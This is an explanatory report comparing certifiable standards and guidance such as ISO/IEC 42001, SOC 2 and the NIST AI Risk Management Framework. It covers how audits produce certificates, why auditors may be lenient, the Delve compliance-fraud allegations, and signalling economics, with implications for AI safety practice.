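# Why companies adopt standards they can be certified against, and what that means for AI safety practice

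## Certificates, audit reports and guidance: the frameworks compared

Companies that sell products built on artificial intelligence (AI) often have to show customers that they keep the risks under control. Two documents from 2023 offer different ways to do this. A small software firm whose product screens job applications, for example, could download the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, for free and apply as much of it as it sees fit. No one would check the firm's work, and it would get no certificate. The firm could instead buy ISO/IEC 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization for 225 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023), set up the arrangements that the 51-page standard requires, and pay an outside auditor to examine them. The auditor's fee and the staff time will cost far more than the document,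 but a firm that passes gets a certificate that its sales staff can send to every customer who asks.

The two routes overlap a good deal. Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that one set of internal controls and records could serve both, and a firm can start with the free document and pay for the audit later. It would be paying mostly for an outsider's finding. That finding may explain why companies adopt some standards and ignore other good advice. If so, any AI safety practice without a certificate would start at a disadvantage. Testing this explanation requires careful use of terms, because people in the trade use "standard", "certified" and "accredited" loosely.

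### What the words mean

A standard is an agreed document that sets out how to make or do something. ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish standards even for everyday goods such as hair dryers, as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes. Only some standards are suited to certification. These consist largely of requirements, fixed before the audit begins, that an organisation either meets or fails to meet. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess its AI risks and run internal audits, and an auditor can check whether it has done each of these.

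Guidance is recommended practice that an organisation may follow as it sees fit, with no official finding that it has done so. The NIST framework is guidance, but ISO publishes guidance too. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on AI risk, and even ISO/IEC 42001, which is certifiable, has an annex of implementation advice to support its requirements. A company can also use a certifiable standard as guidance. DNV, which sells certification, acknowledges in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that an organisation can adopt a recognised management standard without ever seeking the certificate.

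ISO/IEC 17000, which sets out the formal vocabulary for what an auditor produces, defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that an object fulfils specified requirements (ISO, 2020). This definition includes a company vouching for itself. If the job-screening firm announces on its website that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO calls the statement a declaration. If the statement comes from a body that is independent of the firm and has no interest in using the product, ISO calls it certification. ISO has no special word for the statement that results when a large customer sends its own people to inspect the firm. From here on, this report uses attestation to mean only a formal statement by an independent party that stated criteria are met. That includes ISO certificates and the reports that accountants write on technology companies, although accountants do not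 call those reports certificates.

Every attestation has a scope, which is the part of the organisation and the products it covers. Its legal force is also limited. ISO states in a note to its definition that the assurance is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. On its certification page, it prohibits any use of its logo in connection with a certificate and refers companies to external certification bodies, the private firms that carry out the audits. To accredit one of these firms, a national accreditation body examines whether it is competent and impartial and works consistently. In January 2026, about two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against it. According to CEPA, this was the first such accreditation under the British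 scheme. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, only in 2025.

Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as the work of accredited bodies. The system is meant to run that way, but ISO tells companies that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one. A buyer who receives a certificate therefore has to check whether it is genuine and whether the firm that issued it is accredited, and can use an international database, CertSearch, to do so. The accreditation bodies have a world organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over from two older associations.

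A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects itself, not how its product performs. A product standard for hair dryers might limit how hot the casing may get, which a laboratory could measure. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, contains nothing comparable for a job-screening model. ISO describes it as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation rather than a look at the details of particular applications. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A company could in principle hold a valid certificate and sell a mediocre model, so long as it had assessed the risks, recorded its decisions and followed its own procedures.

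### The five frameworks

ISO 9001 is the oldest of the five and the model for much of what came later. It covers quality management, and Global ACI calls it the most widely used standard in that field. A firm must show that it can consistently meet customer and legal requirements, and must keep improving the system it uses to do so. "Quality" here means providing what the customer asked for, even if that is a cheap product. A certification body issues the firm's certificate. The final draft of the latest edition (ISO, 2026) keeps the requirements generic so that they fit organisations of any type or size. ISO published the new edition on 16 September 2026, and certified firms have three years to move to it.

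ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same approach to information security. ISO and IEC wrote it jointly, and the current edition dates from 2022. A firm identifies the risks to the information it holds, decides how to treat each one, puts safeguards such as access limits and backups in place, and keeps evidence that they work. A certification body then issues a certificate. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from one of the associations that Global ACI replaced, lists ISO/IEC 27001 alongside certification programmes for food safety and energy management, which suggests how widely the ISO 9001 approach has spread.

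The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2 for service companies, such as cloud providers, that handle other firms' data. An older report, SOC 1, covers controls that affect a client's financial reporting. SOC 2, as KPMG's *SOC2* explains, covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A licensed, independent accountant examines the company's controls and gives the company a report that contains an opinion and a detailed description of its system. When SOC 2 was new, the Journal of Accountancy said one of its purposes was to give accountants an opportunity to expand their attestation business. Accountants and certification bodies both sell such services, so they have a commercial interest when they explain why companies need an attestation.

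Two published reports show how much SOC 2 reports can vary. The one on QuesTek Innovations (2025), a materials-engineering company, is a Type 2 report, which means the accountant examined whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked throughout a stated period, in this case the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. (A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls at a single date.) The QuesTek report applies only the security criteria, while the report on ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, also applies the criteria for availability and confidentiality. Neither covers processing integrity, the category that comes closest to testing whether a system produces correct results. Companies may choose which categories to include beyond security, but a customer who sees only the words "SOC 2" will not know that processing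 integrity was left out.

The AICPA may soon revise the SOC 2 criteria. It opened a public consultation in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification that involves reviewing the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

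ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them. Broadly, a firm must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, document its decisions, monitor what happens and respond to problems. The standard shares clause numbers and wording with other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO, 2023), so a company already certified against ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise much of the layout. ISO sells the two standards together at a ten per cent discount. A firm that passes its audit receives a certificate, typically valid for three years with a smaller audit every year (Dhiman).

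NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work with companies and public bodies. Congress had directed NIST to develop it. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the job-screening firm, Govern would mean deciding who answers for the product, and Map would mean working out where customers will use it and whom it could hurt. Under Measure, the firm might test whether the product wrongly rejects some groups of applicants more often than others, and under Manage it would decide what to do about the result. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with twelve areas of risk and, by Dhiman's count, more than two hundred suggested actions. Some of this material deals more directly with the AI system's behaviour than a management system standard does. NIST runs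 no certification, so a firm that follows the framework has only the records it chose to keep.

| Framework | Object checked | Who checks | What is issued | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality management system | Certification body | Certificate | Usually three years, with yearly audits in between |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security management system | Certification body | Certificate | Usually three years, with yearly audits in between |
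| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Licensed independent accountant | Report with an opinion | No expiry date; a Type 2 report covers a stated past period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Certification body | Certificate | Usually three years, with yearly audits in between |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No official check | Nobody outside the firm | Nothing | Not applicable |

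An ISO certificate has an expiry date, so a buyer can treat it as current until then. A SOC 2 report covers the past, so buyers who rely on one usually want a new one every year.

None of the five frameworks is a law, although a law or a contract can make one of them compulsory. ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, has published the national version. Certification against it does not prove compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The European standards organisations published a separate standard for that purpose in July 2026. According to CEPA, once the European Commission formally recognises that standard, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that it covers. Many companies will probably want to use both standards.

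### Two questions about certifiability

A simple comparison of the five frameworks cannot show whether certifiability itself causes companies to adopt a standard, because the frameworks differ in many other ways. ISO 9001 dates from 1987 and the NIST framework from 2023, and some frameworks have a whole industry of auditors and consultants promoting them. Customer demand may also explain both why a standard is certifiable and why it is popular. If customers already demand proof of security, a committee has good reason to write a certifiable security standard, and companies have good reason to adopt it. Certification also leaves a public trace, whereas a firm that works through the NIST framework may leave none, so certifiable standards would look more popular than guidance even if they were not. The most useful comparisons are between firms that follow the same content with and without certification,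 for example firms that follow ISO 9001 with an audit and firms that follow it without one.

Certification may also draw effort away from work that no certificate covers. Economists call this crowding out, where a reward for some tasks lowers the effort people put into others. The concern is greatest for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of safety staff and its customers ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Staff can't spend the hours they use to prepare for the audit on testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But if the certificate wins contracts, the developer might hire more safety staff, who might also do some of the uncertified work. Neglect of a practice would not be enough to show crowding out, since developers may neglect it because it is expensive, delays a product, or is something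 nobody yet knows how to do well. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that developers put less into such work than they would have if the certificate had never existed.

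## How an audit produces a certificate, and where it fails

### An ISO audit from application to renewal

Suppose the job-screening firm decides to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first has to settle the scope. It might include the screening tool that corporate customers already buy and leave out a video-interview product still in development, which would make the audit shorter and cheaper. The firm then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability. This document lists the safeguards in the standard's annex, which auditors call controls, and records which ones the firm applies and why it leaves out the others. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls and ISO/IEC 27001 has 93. ISO 9001 has no such list, so a firm that wants only a quality certificate skips this step.

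The firm must also audit itself, and its top managers must review the results. It then gets quotes from certification bodies and hires one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for every body that certifies management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor mostly reads documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the firm is ready for stage 2. The firm gets some time to close any gaps. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, usually on site, and checks records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the firm's procedure requires a second engineer to approve every change to the screening model, the auditor asks to see the approvals for a sample of changes.

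Nobody could afford an audit that checked everything, so auditors sample, and some faults get through. Suppose the firm changed its model 200 times last year and skipped the approval ten times. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all ten. Auditors also sample sites. Under a long-standing rule for companies with many similar sites, the certification body visits roughly the square root of their number at the first audit, or five of 25 branches.

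An auditor who finds that the firm does not meet a requirement records a non-conformity. A non-conformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, for instance because the firm never assessed its AI risks. A missing signature in a system that otherwise works would be minor. The firm has to correct a major non-conformity, and the certification body has to verify the correction, before it can issue a certificate. For a minor one, the firm only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. If the certification body can't verify the corrections of major non-conformities within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

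Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the firm. The certificate gives the firm's name, the standard, the scope and the dates, but not the non-conformities, so a buyer cannot tell a firm that passed easily from one that needed three rounds of corrections. A firm that does poorly in its first audit usually has to spend more time and money, but it can still get the certificate if it persists.

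The yearly visits that follow, called surveillance audits, cover only part of the system. The auditor checks what the firm did about earlier non-conformities, how it handles complaints and what has changed. Before the three years run out, auditors review the whole system again and a new cycle starts. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime, but it sees little of what the firm does between visits, when the job-screening firm could replace its model several times.

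### A SOC 2 engagement

If the firm's American customers ask for a SOC 2 report, it hires an accountant instead. The firm chooses which categories the report will cover besides security, writes a description of its system and lists its controls. The AICPA's criteria are general, and the firm decides how to meet them. One criterion is roughly that only authorised people can access the data. The firm might meet it by having a manager approve each new account and closing the accounts of departing staff within a day. A second firm could meet the same criterion with quite different controls, and both could get clean reports.

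A Type 2 report requires more evidence than a Type 1 because the accountant has to draw samples from the whole period and record how many failed. If nobody closed the accounts of departing staff in the second month, a Type 2 test could detect this, but a Type 1 report from before that month could not. Some controls operate only after an event such as a security incident. If the firm had no incident during the period, the accountant reports that the control could not be tested.

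The accountant's opinion comes at the front of the report. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria in all material respects, a qualified opinion means they did so apart from a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they did not. The accountant can also disclaim an opinion if there is too little evidence. Management's written assertion comes next, followed by the system description and, in a Type 2 report, each test and its result. A careful reader can therefore find failures that an ISO certificate would leave out, even when the opinion is unqualified.

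A SOC 2 report is much more detailed than an ISO certificate, which is public but contains very little information. However, the accountant restricts the report to the company, its customers and others who know enough to understand it, and companies usually ask prospective customers to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can read it. As a result, outsiders normally can't compare hundreds of SOC 2 reports.

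### Who checks the auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body from designing a client's management system and then certifying it, and an auditor who has advised the client must stay off its audits for at least two years. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for audits of AI management systems, especially on what the audit team must know. An auditor with twenty years in factory quality control may never have seen a training dataset, and would struggle to judge whether a firm had understood the risks in one. Certification bodies that issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024 had to work from the general rules and drafts of ISO/IEC 42006.

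A national accreditation body enforces these rules on the certification bodies that apply to it. Its assessors visit each applicant's offices, read a sample of client files and watch some of its auditors audit clients on site. Each European Union country has a single accreditation body, which may not run for profit, while in the United States several compete. Certification bodies pay for accreditation, so the inspected pay the inspector at this level too, although a European certification body has less chance to choose between accreditation bodies.

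Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Those that pass join an arrangement to recognise each other's work, which lets a buyer in Brazil rely on a certificate from a firm that the British body has accredited. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for certification bodies until Global ACI took over in January 2026. Each layer checks only a small sample of the work below it, and both an accreditation body and a certification body sit between Global ACI and the records of a job-screening firm.

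SOC 2 has no accreditation bodies and relies on the accountant's licence instead. Most US state boards of accountancy let only licensed accounting firms do this work, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. It also reports that the AICPA had seen software vendors list audit providers that did not appear to be licensed. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have their practice reviewed every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Until recently, a reviewer might look at only one SOC 2 file, which could show whether that file was complete but not whether the accountant had used the same text for many other clients.

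### What makes a requirement auditable

An auditor arrives after the work is done, stays a few days at the client's expense, and has to defend each finding to a colleague who was not there. Some sensible requirements cannot be audited under these conditions.

The auditor needs a stated criterion, because a requirement like "The tool must treat applicants fairly" can be checked in ways that give different answers. Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 100 are qualified, and in group B, 50 are. The tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to. It therefore accepts 90 people from group A and 55 from group B. Qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, yet group B's overall acceptance rate is only 61 per cent of group A's. Whether the tool is fair depends on which comparison matters,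 and the auditor can't decide that during the audit. New York City has settled part of the question by law. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have needed an independent auditor to compare acceptance rates by sex and by race. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor reports the ratios without finding the tool fair or unfair.

The evidence also has to last until the auditor comes. Two engineers who spend an afternoon arguing about how their model might fail may do more for safety than any form, but an auditor can't inspect their discussion unless one of them writes it down. Auditors therefore ask for minutes, tickets and logs. This gives firms a reason to produce records, and a dishonest firm can produce them without doing the work they describe.

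Competent auditors should reach the same finding from the same evidence. They will probably agree on whether a firm carried out a risk assessment last year, but may well disagree on whether it was a good one. If the certificate depended on that judgement, clients would soon learn which auditors were easier to please. Writers of certifiable standards can avoid much of this problem by requiring a process and a record of it, but their standards then cover less of how well the process works.

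The firm will also compare the price of the audit with the contracts the certificate might bring in. It may accept four days of interviews and document checks, but not three months of outside experiments on its model. A certification body could offer the longer examination, but a rival that did only what the standard required would quote a lower price, and both would issue certificates for the same standard.

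These conditions favor requirements that an outsider can check easily, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most. A requirement that no auditor could check today may be routine to check in ten years if measurement improves or a law sets a definition.

### When the client chooses the auditor and pays

In both ISO certification and SOC 2, the client sets the scope, picks the auditor and pays the bill. ISO rules forbid a certificate with a misleading scope, and a SOC 2 report has to describe the system it covers. Neither rule requires a company to include its riskiest product. A buyer who does not read the scope may assume the certificate covers the whole company.

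An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client's yearly visits, renewal and any other certificates to a competitor. A client that simply shops around for a quick, cheap and friendly auditor creates much the same pressure as one that bribes or threatens. But an auditor who signs anything may lose a licence, an accreditation or a good reputation. The best test of how these pressures balance comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

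Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid the randomly assigned auditors more for accurate readings.

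Under the old arrangement, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from a chimney, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. The new arrangement made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and reported more truthfully only where the new terms applied. Since the people and instruments were the same, this is strong evidence that the problem was the terms of the job.

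The plants also reduced their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. A standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose once the regulator saw their true readings.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. The audits also covered something an engineer can measure again the next day. If an auditor accepts a shallow risk assessment, there is no wrong number to find, and a second auditor who objects may just have a different opinion. The plants faced a regulator with the power to close them, while a firm that wants an ISO certificate faces customers who may never ask about the audit. Even so, management system audits could in principle use random assignment and central payment, and repeat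 checks would work well for the parts that rest on records, such as whether an engineer approved a model change. The trial gives good reason to doubt that professional duty alone will keep auditors honest, though it doesn't show how many ISO or SOC 2 audits are bad.

### The Delve case

Software vendors have added another commercial interest. A young company that needs a SOC 2 report now often buys a compliance platform, which gathers evidence, supplies template policies and may introduce the auditor. Accountants find that these tools speed up the work, but the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "fast and easy" threaten SOC credibility* reported in February 2026 that they were worried about the vendors' marketing. It warned that a large number of poor reports could erode confidence in SOC 2. The following month, an anonymous writer accused one of these vendors of fraud.

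Two students who dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 founded Delve. Its valuation quickly reached $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The company says it has more than 1,700 customers. In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed hundreds of them and claimed that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote to clients a few days later. He blamed human error for the exposed spreadsheet, said the linked documents were drafts and assured clients that their reports were valid.

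One of the recipients worked for a client of Delve and began to investigate with people from other client companies. Their account, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, passed them to audit firms that signed without real checks, and offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer describes a sales call on which the price of a SOC 2 package fell from $15,000 to $13,000, and later to $6,000 with ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test (in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems) included. By this account, the client was also partly at fault, because it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate rather than take the time to rewrite them.

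Some of the evidence comes from the leaked files. DeepDelver counts 575 of them, made up of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms. One awkward sentence about endpoint security, the protection of laptops and similar devices, appears in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, or 99.8 per cent. This does not mean that the reports were 99.8 per cent identical. Shared wording in a description of controls is weak evidence of fraud, since companies that buy the same software may well use the same controls.

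The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the stated conclusion for the same four controls is that the auditor could not test them because the relevant event had not occurred. One of them concerns significant changes to staff roles. If each company had a 99 per cent chance of getting through its three-month period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7 per cent. At a more realistic 95 per cent, it would be about two in a million. Another control requires insurance against cyber attacks, which an auditor could check by asking for the policy. The conclusion in every report is that there had been no cyber incidents, which has nothing to do with whether the company was insured. DeepDelver also says that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its system.

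Delve denies all of this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the shared text to standard controls and to templates that auditors supply, and calls the board minutes and policies starting points for clients to finish. In a later statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, Delve said, "We have never signed an audit report," and compared its role to that of tax preparation software. The Tech reported that in a video on 3 April, the founders called the accusations a smear campaign and a cyberattack by a malicious actor.

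Both sides agree that Delve supplied drafts and that the drafts shared much of their text. They disagree about what the auditors did next. Templates can explain identical lists of controls, and even identical placeholder results if an auditor later replaced them with real findings, but they cannot justify a final report in which an accountant signed results that nobody had obtained. The leak alone does not prove that the final reports were false. Comparing the leaked drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would do much to settle this.

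Buyers' own checks seem to have been an uneven safeguard. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, which the company could not honestly produce, so it lost several deals. The stricter buyers were in effect repeating part of the audit, which a SOC 2 report is supposed to spare them.

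The business consequences came quickly. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three clients, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, that said they were moving to rival platforms. Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* reports that all eleven clients named in the accusations were contacted, and none of the handful that replied stood by the company. Delve later offered its active customers free repeat audits and said it was rebuilding its network of auditors, according to *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. None of this shows that the accusations are true, because a client has good reason to leave a vendor that is under suspicion even if it thinks the vendor is probably innocent.

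Delve has also been sued over a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies. Mercor confirmed the breach in the spring of 2026. The attackers had got in through LiteLLM, software that Mercor used (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to an article carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one of the lawsuits names Delve alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's developer because Delve had handled the developer's compliance with certain industry standards. The complaint cites the whistleblower's account, but it is itself only an allegation, and the plaintiffs would have to connect the breach to something Delve did or failed to do.

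The AICPA has responded with a notice in its *System and Organization Controls*, saying it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice does not name Delve and reaches no conclusion. It is aimed mainly at the auditors. If they broke professional standards, skipped peer review or had no licence, the AICPA says it will act against those who are its members and help state boards pursue unlicensed firms. The AICPA has no comparable authority over a software company.

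It has meanwhile tightened its advice to the whole profession. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, from April 2026, explains how a vendor can compromise an auditor without altering the report. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a strong motive to please that vendor. The vendor may also sell the audit as part of a package and set the fee, or promise customers a finishing date before the auditor has seen any evidence. If such threats are serious and no safeguard removes them, the auditor has to turn the work down. The auditor also cannot let a vendor guarantee a clean result on its behalf.

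In May the AICPA told peer reviewers to look for copying in SOC 2 engagements. When the timetable seems unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now compare several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners in the accounting firm. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the engagements fail to meet professional standards if the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the accountant did not fit the work to each client. This applies whether the accountant or a software company wrote the text. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on 1 June. Reviews happen only every three years, so a firm last reviewed in the spring of 2026 might not face the new comparison until 2029.

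## What a certificate is worth to the firm that holds it

Anyone can buy ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family of standards, and run a factory by it. If the requirements reduce waste and mistakes, the factory benefits whether or not an auditor visits. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) suggests that so many firms still pay for the audit because buyers reward the certificate itself.

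Certification is expensive enough that firms' reasons for seeking it need explaining. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) puts the average cost of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate at about $100,000, and higher for large firms and those whose security falls well short of the standard. The work typically takes six to 18 months, according to *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen). Some of the money pays for training and new safeguards, which a firm would need even if it followed the standard without seeking certification. The auditor's fee and the staff time spent assembling evidence go mostly toward the certificate itself.

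Some firms follow a standard but choose not to get certified. Özmen and colleagues summarise a 2023 survey by Mirtsch of German firms that followed ISO/IEC 27001, some with a certificate and some without. Many of those without one had no plans to get it, because customers, lawmakers and their own top managers were not pressing for it.

### What a buyer cannot see

An employer buying a job-screening tool has to pick a good supplier and later find out whether that supplier is keeping its promises. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls these the selection problem and the monitoring problem. Both are hard because the supplier knows much more than the buyer.

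Some qualities of a product show up only after repeated observation or at great expense. Cihon and colleagues call them credence attributes, and bias is one of their examples. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 24 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. An employer that receives 50 applications from each group could easily see a gap of that size by chance, even if the tool were unbiased. Someone who pooled 5,000 applications per group from many employers could be almost certain that the gap was real.

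Potemkin attributes are qualities of a product that a buyer cannot observe from outside the firm, however long they watch. One example is whether the developers tested a tool thoroughly before they released it. If one firm tested its tool and another was just lucky, the two tools could behave identically for years, and data from customers would not show which firm had done the testing. To find out, somebody has to go into the firms and check their records.

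An ISO audit deals mainly with Potemkin attributes, which buyers can't check by testing the product, because a management system consists of things people do inside the firm. The certificate should therefore be worth most to buyers who care how a supplier works.

### When a certificate works as a signal

A supplier with bad practices can write as good a description of its practices as a supplier with good ones. That may be why so few firms advertise that they follow a standard without being certified. Özmen and colleagues checked the websites of 97 large Finnish technology companies in 2025 and found 35 with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and only seven that followed the standard without one. Those seven could include firms already under audit, and the count would miss companies that followed the standard without saying so on their websites.

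The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how buyers can learn something from what a seller does when they can't trust what it says. His example, as Valero-Gil, Daddi and colleagues recount in *Determinants and benefits of over-certification*, was the job market, where able applicants use higher education to distinguish themselves from less able ones. This works if education is easier for able people to get. A signal in this sense is an observable act that tells buyers about hidden quality because it costs a good supplier less than a bad one. A certificate separates good firms from bad ones when

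cost to a good firm < reward < cost to a bad firm.

The reward is the extra profit that the certificate brings in, before subtracting the cost of getting it.

Suppose a certificate costs a good firm $40,000, because it already does most of what the standard requires, and a bad firm $120,000, because it also has to build the parts it lacks. If the reward for certifying is $80,000, a good firm gains $40,000 and a bad firm would lose $40,000, so only good firms certify and buyers can rely on the certificate. If the reward is $150,000, both kinds of firm gain, so everyone certifies and the certificate no longer helps buyers choose. If it is $30,000, no firm certifies.

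Now suppose a lenient auditor accepts weak evidence, which cuts the bad firm's cost to $60,000. The range of rewards at which only good firms seek certification shrinks from $40,000–$120,000 to $40,000–$60,000, so the $80,000 reward attracts bad firms too.

| Reward | Who certifies with a strict auditor | Who certifies with a lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | No one | No one |
| $50,000 | Good firms only | Good firms only |
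| $80,000 | Good firms only | Everyone |
| $150,000 | Everyone | Everyone |

The table treats the reward as fixed, but buyers will pay certified firms less once they notice that some are bad. Suppose half of all firms are good, and a supplier known to be good earns $80,000 more than one known to be bad. If every firm certified, a certified firm would have an even chance of being good, and the certificate would be worth only $40,000. Bad firms would then lose money on it and some would drop out, which would raise its value. This stops when the certificate is worth $60,000 and a bad firm just breaks even on it. At that point a third of the bad firms hold certificates, so one certified firm in four is bad. A good firm's gain has halved, from $40,000 to $20,000, although its practices and costs haven't changed. Good firms therefore have a reason to want strict auditors, even though each would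 like its own audit to be easy.

If a certificate is as easy for bad firms to get as for good ones, no reward for holding it will lead only the good firms to get certified. If the accusations against Delve are true, something close to this happened there, because a firm with poor security could use the same ready-made evidence as one with good security.

Real costs seem to differ in the way the model requires, since Deane and colleagues report that firms with larger gaps in their security pay more. The penalty for failing fits the model less well. Cihon and colleagues recommend a heavy penalty, such as damage to the firm's reputation, but a firm that fails an ISO audit can usually try again without its customers hearing about it. A bad firm that applies therefore risks little more than time and money. Cihon and colleagues also warn that an assessment can be so burdensome that firms which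 meet the criteria stay away. In the model, that would mean the good firm's cost had risen above the reward.

Certification can still be useful when every firm certifies. The bad firm spends most of its $120,000 on fixing its faults, so with a strict auditor and a large reward, the worst supplier on the market may be much better than it used to be, but only if the firm makes real changes and doesn't just produce new paperwork.

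The reward also depends on what buyers already know about the firm. Özmen and colleagues point out that a company with a famous brand or many patents may gain little from a certificate, because it can show its competence in other ways. A good firm that buyers haven't heard of has more to gain.

Some organisations hold two certificates for nearly the same thing, which is hard to explain by operational benefits. The European Union's environmental management scheme, EMAS, already includes the requirements of the ISO environmental standard, ISO 14001, so adding an ISO 14001 certificate can't require much new environmental work. Yet Valero-Gil and colleagues cite two studies in which more than 80 per cent of EMAS-certified organisations held both. The ISO certificate may still be useful with a customer in Japan or Brazil who knows ISO but has never heard of EMAS. Valero-Gil and colleagues conclude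 from their own sample of 418 European organisations that firms collect overlapping certificates mainly for their reputation.

### One audit in place of many questionnaires

A certificate could also pay for itself in a market where every supplier was good. Business customers often send a supplier long questionnaires about security and risk before they sign a contract. If 50 customers a year sent one to the job-screening firm, and each took 20 hours to answer at $75 an hour, the firm would spend $1,500 per questionnaire, or $75,000 a year. If the firm got a certificate for $30,000 a year and 40 of the customers accepted it instead, the ten remaining questionnaires would cost $15,000. The firm would then spend $45,000 a year and save $30,000. The 40 customers would save money too, because they would no longer have to check the firm's answers.

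Suppose the firm follows the NIST framework instead. It could answer customers faster by writing one good description of its practices and sending it to all of them. That would satisfy customers who are willing to take the firm's word, and for them an audit would be unnecessary. But a customer that wants proof would still have to check the description, because the firm wrote it. The next such customer would have to check it again, unless it trusted the first customer's work. Many customers will accept the same finding from an independent auditor, so they don't each have to check.

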